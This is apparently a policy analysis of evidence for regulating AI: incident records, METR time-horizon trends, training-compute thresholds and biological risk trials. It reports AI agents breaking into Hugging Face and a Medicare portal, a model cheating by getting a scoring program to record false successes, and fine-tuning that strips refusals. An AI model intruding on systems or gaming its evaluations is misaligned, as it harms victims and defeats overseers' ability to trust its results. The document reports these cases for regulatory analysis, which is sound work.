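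Outside investigators also need access to the right period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI itself says the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in May. The outside analysis is therefore a check on the attack but not on most of the run-up to it.

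Companies must also keep records for longer than it takes to discover an incident. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence of the Medicare breach could have been gone more than three weeks before the company documented the breach. A regulator that sets a minimum storage period should base it on the longest discovery delays rather than the average.

### When the records are not enough

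A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is much harder to explain than an intrusion. The transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to suggest getting help, but not what the person would have done without the conversation. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so heavy use before a death does not establish that the chatbot contributed to it.

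Some deaths will follow chatbot use by coincidence. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot every week, and one in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, there will be 1,000 deaths in the year, each within a week of using it. Now suppose that the chatbot raises the risk by 5%, so that there are 1,050. For one of those deaths chosen at random,

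chance that the chatbot made the difference = 1 − (risk without it ÷ risk with it) = 1 − (1 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 5%

The formula assumes that the chatbot never prevents a suicide. If it caused 150 deaths and prevented 100, the total would still be 1,050, but the chance that it caused any given death would be 150 in 1,050, or about 14%. A transcript can greatly raise or lower that chance in a particular case. A regulator may be able to establish that a chatbot causes about 50 extra deaths a year without being able to identify any of them. That would be enough to justify stronger safeguards, but a court deciding who should pay for a particular death would have to consider whether the chatbot caused that death.

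Many cases fall between these extremes. A 16-year-old used Claude to plan his way down a mountain near Vancouver, and rescuers had to fetch him from the base of a cliff. AI Central reports that the route did not exist, which a transcript could confirm. But he was inexperienced and alone on a dangerous peak, so he might have needed rescuing even with a paper map. It is reasonable to call Claude's advice a cause of the accident, but a transcript alone would not show whether it was the main one.

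### What drug safety can and cannot lend

Drug regulators have long dealt with similar uncertainty, because people who take medicines are often ill already. To judge a single case, specialists can use a standard set of questions such as the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. The total score classes the drug's role as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. The table applies five of the scale's questions to AI.

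| Question | Agent's intrusion | Suicide after chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm come after the exposure? | Logs can show the exact order | Yes, but this is also true of coincidences |
| Did it stop when the exposure stopped? | Often possible to check | Impossible to check after a death |
| Did it return with a new exposure? | Researchers can rerun the agent in a sealed copy of the system | Researchers can rerun only the chatbot's side |
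| Did a larger dose make it worse? | Of little use, since one run can do all the damage | Misleading, since distress can lead to heavier use |
| Could something else explain it? | Records may rule out other intruders | Illness, bereavement and other causes may be present |

The third question is easier to answer for agents than for drugs. A doctor can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, but a developer can run the same agent a hundred times in a sealed environment and count how often it tries to break out. This requires the developer to have kept the exact model, tools and settings, plus the agents' messages if several were involved. Researchers can also replay a dead person's messages to a chatbot to see how often it gives a dangerous answer. This tests the chatbot's safeguards but can't show how its answers affected the person.

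Another question on the Naranjo scale is whether earlier reports have linked the drug to the same reaction. Earlier reports are weaker evidence for chatbots, because a chatbot gives different answers to different people and may run on a new model by the time of the next case. A pattern of harm from one version is a reason to test the next, but it doesn't prove that the next version caused a similar harm.

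The four categories would be useful in incident databases. An official could count definite and probable cases separately from possible ones, and a "possible" case could still lead to an investigation. A case's category would have to be open to revision, because companies learn more as they investigate. In July OpenAI said that one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was a "prerelease" model, but its technical report in August described the main one as a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. The difference matters to an official worried about the company's next product. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changes to such accounts are no failure as long as the company dates its corrections and makes them openly.

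California's proposed 48-hour deadline would leave little time to establish a cause, and a company that had to be sure before reporting would report late or not at all. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets companies send an incomplete first report and a full one later. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have told the Australian government in August that an agent appeared to have entered the Medicare portal, and Services Australia could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI investigated.

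## How well do capability trends predict risk?

For a legislator choosing when a duty will begin, trend series seem more useful than incident reports, which describe past harm and often arrive months late. If AI models have improved at a steady pace for years, an official can extend the trend to estimate when they will be able to do something dangerous. That estimate is useful only if the pace holds and the measured quantity is related to harm, and both assumptions have problems.

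### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A score of 70% on a coding test is hard to interpret, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The average of the successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. For each model METR fits a curve, which can be written as

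chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The model then has a 67% chance of completing a six-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 24-hour one. Its chance reaches 80% for three-hour tasks, and 99% only for tasks of about seven minutes.

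METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but no 99% time horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people need, not in how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project could be much faster.

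Most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but very different time horizons. An official worried about biology therefore can't use the software figure.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability from the pattern of scores. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale when models master the old ones. It covers more kinds of work than METR's suite and should be able to measure progress for longer. However, its points have no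 natural unit, so an official can't tell from a 14-point gain what people can now do with the new model.

Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's own estimate for models since 2023. This agreement provides less support than a match between independent estimates would, because the rule of thumb was derived from the models METR had measured.

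### Extending the line to a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a legislature wants a safety rule in force before a model reaches 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The horizon would have to double log₂(160 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.7 times to reach that length. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and METR (2026) gives a different one for each starting year. The last column assumes that a legislator introduces a bill in December 2026 and it comes into force a year later.

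| Trend since | Doubling time | 160 hours reached | A law in force from December 2027 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | 11 months late |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 6 months late |
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | 2 months early |

The 13-month spread comes entirely from the choice of starting year. It is about as long as the legislative process, so the same bill could be comfortably early or almost a year late. If the bill took eighteen months to pass instead of twelve, it would be late in every row. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, about a year after the fastest trend reaches 160 hours and a month before the slowest does.

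The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the date would be July 2026 if the true value were 66 hours and November 2027 if it were 5.3 hours.

METR has also changed the trend by changing its tasks. When it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the AI models being compared were mostly the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper.

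*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase after 2023, so the 89-day and 131-day trends may both overstate how fast horizons will grow from here.

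*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how errors in human task completion times affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the completion times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 131 days per doubling, such an error would shift the forecast by about five months in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

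### When the tasks run out

The three trends in the table imply horizons of about 122, 58 and 34 hours by the end of November 2026. METR warns that its January 2026 suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. All three predictions exceed that limit, so testing the latest models with the suite can't reliably show which trend is right.

A test is saturated when it can't distinguish between models because they all pass nearly all of it. METR's suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates. With so few hard tasks, small decisions by the analysts start to affect the results. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

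The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated by getting the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The trends in the table implied between 20 and 36 hours for that month, so the lowest estimate is below all of them and the other two are far above.

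To avoid guessing dates, a legislature might have a duty begin when a model passes a measured threshold, but the rule would have to specify how to score cheating. If the threshold were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have met it under two scoring methods and missed it under the other. The right method isn't obvious. Cheating is weak evidence of whether a model can do honest programming work, but a regulator worried about loss of control might care about it more than about an ordinary success.

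METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and capabilities on tasks that a program can check were still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even there, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

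Longer tasks can measure higher levels of capability, but they also take longer to build and run. For a release decision, METR often has to work with limited time and few tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

### Measuring progress from inside a company

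A public trend also leaves out models that companies use internally before release. From August to October 2026, METR researchers worked at Anthropic with access to unreleased results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own capability index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share.

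If this is right, the dates in every row of the table may be too late, because they are based on a constant doubling time. But METR itself points out that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

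Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A regulator with a legal right to see the unredacted evidence could at least judge the dispute for itself.

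### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of test results have mostly been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative, although she warned against taking the exact figure literally.

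Mechanical extrapolation did no better. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about two hours in April 2025. Doubling that every 196 days, the long-run rate, gives less than six hours for February 2026, about half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for that measurement is wide enough to include six hours, so the miss suggests, but doesn't establish, that the extrapolation was too low.

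Larger groups of forecasters have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers close to the companies also had trouble forecasting progress. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

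Officials should not revise every AI forecast upwards, because the same institute's forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the Active Site laboratory trial.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, also depends on the measure. Zvi thinks acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can now complete are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted.

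### Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Naam's case rests on figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. METR's use of people new to the task might explain up to a tenfold difference, since a specialist can be that much faster, but a factor of three or four would remain. Real work is also messier than a test with a clear goal and automatic marking.

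Naam also argues that real performance is improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to contradict him, because the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. One can compare the two claims by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, treating every task in a range as if its length were the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

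| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends, but the 80% horizon hardly changes. OpenAI's agents may therefore have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before on short ones. The calculation is rough because it uses only two success rates for each month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it shows that whether a company's progress looks rapid or slight can depend on the success rate used to measure it.

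The averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. As the models improve, employees may also give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to iXBT.

How much reliability matters depends on the user. A company that wants to replace an employee needs an agent that rarely fails, but a criminal who attacks a thousand companies can profit even if the agent usually fails. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. But if a model always fails a third of the tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, retrying can't raise its success rate above two thirds. Failed attempts can also set an attacker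 back. A failed intrusion may cost a few dollars in computing, but it may also alert the victim, and a failed virus culture can waste weeks.

### From a longer horizon to more harm

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a regulator would need several more steps to forecast harm. Suppose the best model's horizon grows from 12 hours to 96. At 131 days per doubling, this eightfold increase takes about 13 months. Suppose also that METR's curve applies to two kinds of cyberattack, one that would take a skilled person 20 hours and one that would take 500, and that β is 1.

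| | 20-hour attack | 500-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a 12-hour horizon | 38% | 2.3% |
| Chance of success with a 96-hour horizon | 83% | 16% |
| Increase | 2.2 times | 6.9 times |

When the horizon grows eightfold, the short attack becomes only about twice as likely to succeed, because the older model could often do it already. The long attack becomes seven times as likely to succeed but still usually fails. An official therefore can't turn a doubling time into a growth rate for harm without deciding which attacks matter and estimating how long they take.

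Safeguards can reverse some of these increases. If the new model's developer blocks four out of five attempts and the old model had no safeguards, the chance that a 20-hour attack succeeds falls from 38% to 17%. The chance for the 500-hour attack still rises, from 2.3% to 3.2%. If attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards, both chances rise as much as they did in the original comparison. A chart of the best model's time horizon looks the same in all these cases.

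Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. If they adopt a new model faster than attackers, a longer time horizon could lead to fewer successful attacks, though there could be many more in the meantime if hospitals and small companies take a year to install the repairs. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, whereas a real target may change while an agent is working on it, or a security team may notice the agent and shut it out. The number of attackers may change as well.

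Causing harm with biological weapons also requires physical work, and the laboratory trials found that high scores on written questions did not reliably translate into success at that work. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks performance on hacking tasks directly, so its measure is closer to the harm from cyberattacks, but officials still need to know about targets and defences to judge the risk.

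An official can still use the trend to decide when to investigate those other factors. The fastest of METR's three trends reaches a month-long horizon by January 2027. That is not the most likely outcome, but beginning to test safeguards and survey defences before then would impose little burden. Halting a model's release would impose a far greater burden, and the official would need results from that model and its safeguards to justify a halt.

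## What does training compute tell a regulator?

Capability tests require a finished model, and their results can change with the scoring method. Legislators deciding which developers a law covers have therefore mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute measures the size of the training effort but doesn't directly measure danger. The two have been related closely enough to make compute useful, but the relationship is changing quickly.

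### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Test | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ operations, and the model can generate language, images or video | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Also model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers |
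| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar, plus registration for large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, plus independent audits from 2028 |

The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). New York adopted California's thresholds in a final amendment in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The federal government has since rescinded that order.

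The EU and New York give their compute thresholds different legal force. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that in the EU, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that crossing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that they do. A developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users. In New York, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model there, regardless of its capabilities.

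### Why legislators chose compute

Developers budget for computing power before training, so they can know in advance that a law will apply to them. A duty to handle training data carefully would be hard to impose on a company that learned this only after release. New York's law covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the compute threshold.

Outsiders may also be able to check the training compute figure, since the company that operates a data centre knows how much computing power it supplied. To show why outside checks matter, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Many took no visible steps to comply.

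A high compute threshold spares small developers because computing power is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which few universities or start-ups could afford. A threshold based on number of employees would work less well because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, major AI developers can have small workforces, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

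Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, because compute increases with a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and both usually make a model better. But this holds only among models of a similar kind. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times its lower threshold, that would not count as general-purpose because they only play chess, transcribe speech or model the weather.

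A specialised model can also be dangerous with much less training compute. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The state laws in the table cover only models built for general use, so they might not cover a specialised biology model even if its training compute passed 10²⁶.

### How to estimate it

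A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. For most language models, the first method is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and the tokens are those in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.

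Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An Austrian regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This figure is well above the EU's upper threshold but below the American one.

The hardware method is

training compute = chips × maximum operations per second × seconds × utilisation

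Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days (about 6 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is 40%. The total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Utilisation is often the hardest part for an outsider to know, and at 30% the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵.

The EU accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. An error of 30% matters only for developers whose training compute is close to the threshold.

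The choice of which operations to count can matter more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU counts initial training, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. New York's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed New York's threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

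### How efficiency wears a threshold down

Developers keep getting the same capability from less compute by improving data, model designs and training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

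The table shows how such gains would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The sixfold rate is slightly above the top of Ho's range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

At the threefold rate, a developer in late 2028 could match the capabilities of a model at New York's threshold today with about a ninth of the compute, and would have no obligations under the law. At the sixfold rate, a model with those capabilities would fall below the EU's threshold too. The EU's 30% allowance for error is small by comparison, since a threefold yearly gain reduces the compute needed for a given capability by about that much in three months.

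Ho's group measured how well models predict text. The compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for text prediction, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want an estimate based on hacking tasks.

Newer models can also take less compute to train than their predecessors. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5, the more capable model, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. An official who ranked the two by training compute would have scrutinized the less capable model more closely.

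Heim and Koessler discuss one possible correction, called effective compute, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). It adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a base year

If training methods in 2028 were nine times as efficient as in 2026, a model trained that year with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁶ and would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶. But efficiency is hard to measure because developers keep their best training methods secret, and an industry average would understate the effective compute of the leading company. Compute appealed to legislators because it was easy to measure, and correcting for efficiency would lose much of that advantage.

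### What happens after training

A user can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation each time it runs. The model can reason at greater length, or produce many answers and pick the best. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes a million tokens on one hard problem, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one fifty-millionth of the EU's upper threshold. That may be enough for the model to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but it adds nothing to the model's training compute. The developer may not control how much computation is used, because anyone who has downloaded the model can decide how long to run it.

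A compute threshold can also miss models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This can produce similar capabilities with much less compute. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million (Touma, 2026, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*). The final definition counts only the operations used in training, which makes it simpler to apply but allows a developer to distil a frontier model without being covered by the law.

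Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, which might greatly change its risk while adding very little to its total training compute.

### A first filter or a measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

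Defenders of the thresholds concede much of this. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which makes compute an even weaker proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that regulators should not use compute alone.

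This defence answers part of Hooker's objection. A filter can flag many harmless models if the next step is only an evaluation or a report. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten of them could give serious help with a cyberattack. If 30 models are above the threshold, including nine of those ten, officials can examine 30 models instead of 200 and miss only one dangerous model. If two years later 40 models have the same capability and 20 of those are below the threshold, the filter is just as easy to apply but misses half of the dangerous models.

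Hooker's criticism therefore holds for thresholds that nobody updates, and it applies most to the states that fixed theirs at 10²⁶ operations. The EU is partly protected because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, though officials first have to learn that the model exists. A scientific panel can alert them, and testing a sample of models just below the threshold would also help.

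Some advocates want to use compute as more than a filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, would use compute thresholds to decide when training has to stop. The argument is that testing the finished model would be too late if it could already escape control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, however, argues that compute should not feed directly into such high-stakes decisions. The disagreement depends largely on whether training itself is dangerous. If the danger begins only with release, regulators have time to test the model, and the test is much better evidence than the compute. Regulators who fear the training run itself have little besides compute to go on, but they still have to justify stopping at a particular number of operations.

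### Should the number go up or down?

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to identify. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a threshold based on them has to rise at the same rate. New York's law is aimed at models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A threshold meant to identify dangerous models has to fall, because improved methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability.

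A compute threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient will eventually cover almost every developer. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years to cover equally capable models. At the chip price assumed earlier, that training would cost under $2 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. So a compute threshold cannot indefinitely track a fixed level of danger and also spare small developers. Legislators who care most about the danger would eventually have to switch to capability tests or impose at least a simple duty on a great many developers.

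In Europe, the political pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act.

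The Commission has moved slowly. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal list from February 2026 included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The Commission would need those criteria to designate a capable model below the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not suspend the obligations on general-purpose models.

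## Why does the evidence differ for biological, cyber and persuasion risks?

A compute threshold covers a model regardless of which danger legislators had in mind, but the evidence is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Researchers can measure how much money a chatbot persuades people to give to charity, but they can't ethically test how many people it would help to cause an epidemic. A regulator who demanded the same proof for every risk would regulate the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the worst ones.

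### What decides which evidence can exist

Counting cases of a harm is useful only if the harm happens often enough. If a country records 1,000 cases of some kind of hacking one year and 1,100 the next, chance alone would rarely produce such a rise. But chance could easily produce a rise from four cases to eight, even though the number has doubled.

The evidence also depends on whether the damage comes from many small events or a few disasters. Suppose 1,000 frauds a year cost their victims $10,000 each, and an attack that would do $10 billion in damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss from each is $10 million a year. But in almost every year, records of past harm will include all of the loss from fraud and none from the attack.

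If there are few incidents, researchers may be able to test a safe stand-in, but some stand-ins leave out much more than others. A simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, so breaking into it is close to the real crime. Growing a harmless virus covers only part of what a biological attack would require. A chatbot that argues with a volunteer about tax policy does almost exactly what it would do in a political campaign.

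A company knows at once when criminals have locked it out of its files, but it may never find out that a spy has copied them. A voter who changed her mind after talking to a chatbot may simply think that she learned something.

Finally, somebody has to hold the records that connect a model to a harm and be willing to share them. The developer may have the conversations, the victim may have its network logs, and a social media company may have details of the accounts involved. If the attacker downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer, the developer has no conversations to share.

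### Biology: good evidence about part of the problem

There is no publicly known case in which AI helped someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, so officials have almost no incidents to study. They rely mainly on trials with harmless stand-ins, and the results depend on how much of the work a trial covers. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written problems, while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in a laboratory.

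The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared non-experts using AI with non-experts using only the internet. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, those with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, so the result is stronger evidence than an expert's score for a written plan. But a beginner with a feasible protocol can still fail to carry it out.

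AISI also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That alone does not show uplift, because a few people in the control arm of Hong's trial completed all the core tasks with only the internet.

Even a perfect laboratory trial would leave out the later steps of a biological attack, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, let alone release one. Regulators have to rely on expert judgement about those steps. Cybersecurity experts can compare their estimates with thousands of past attacks, but experts on biological weapons have only a handful of historical cases, nearly all from before modern AI.

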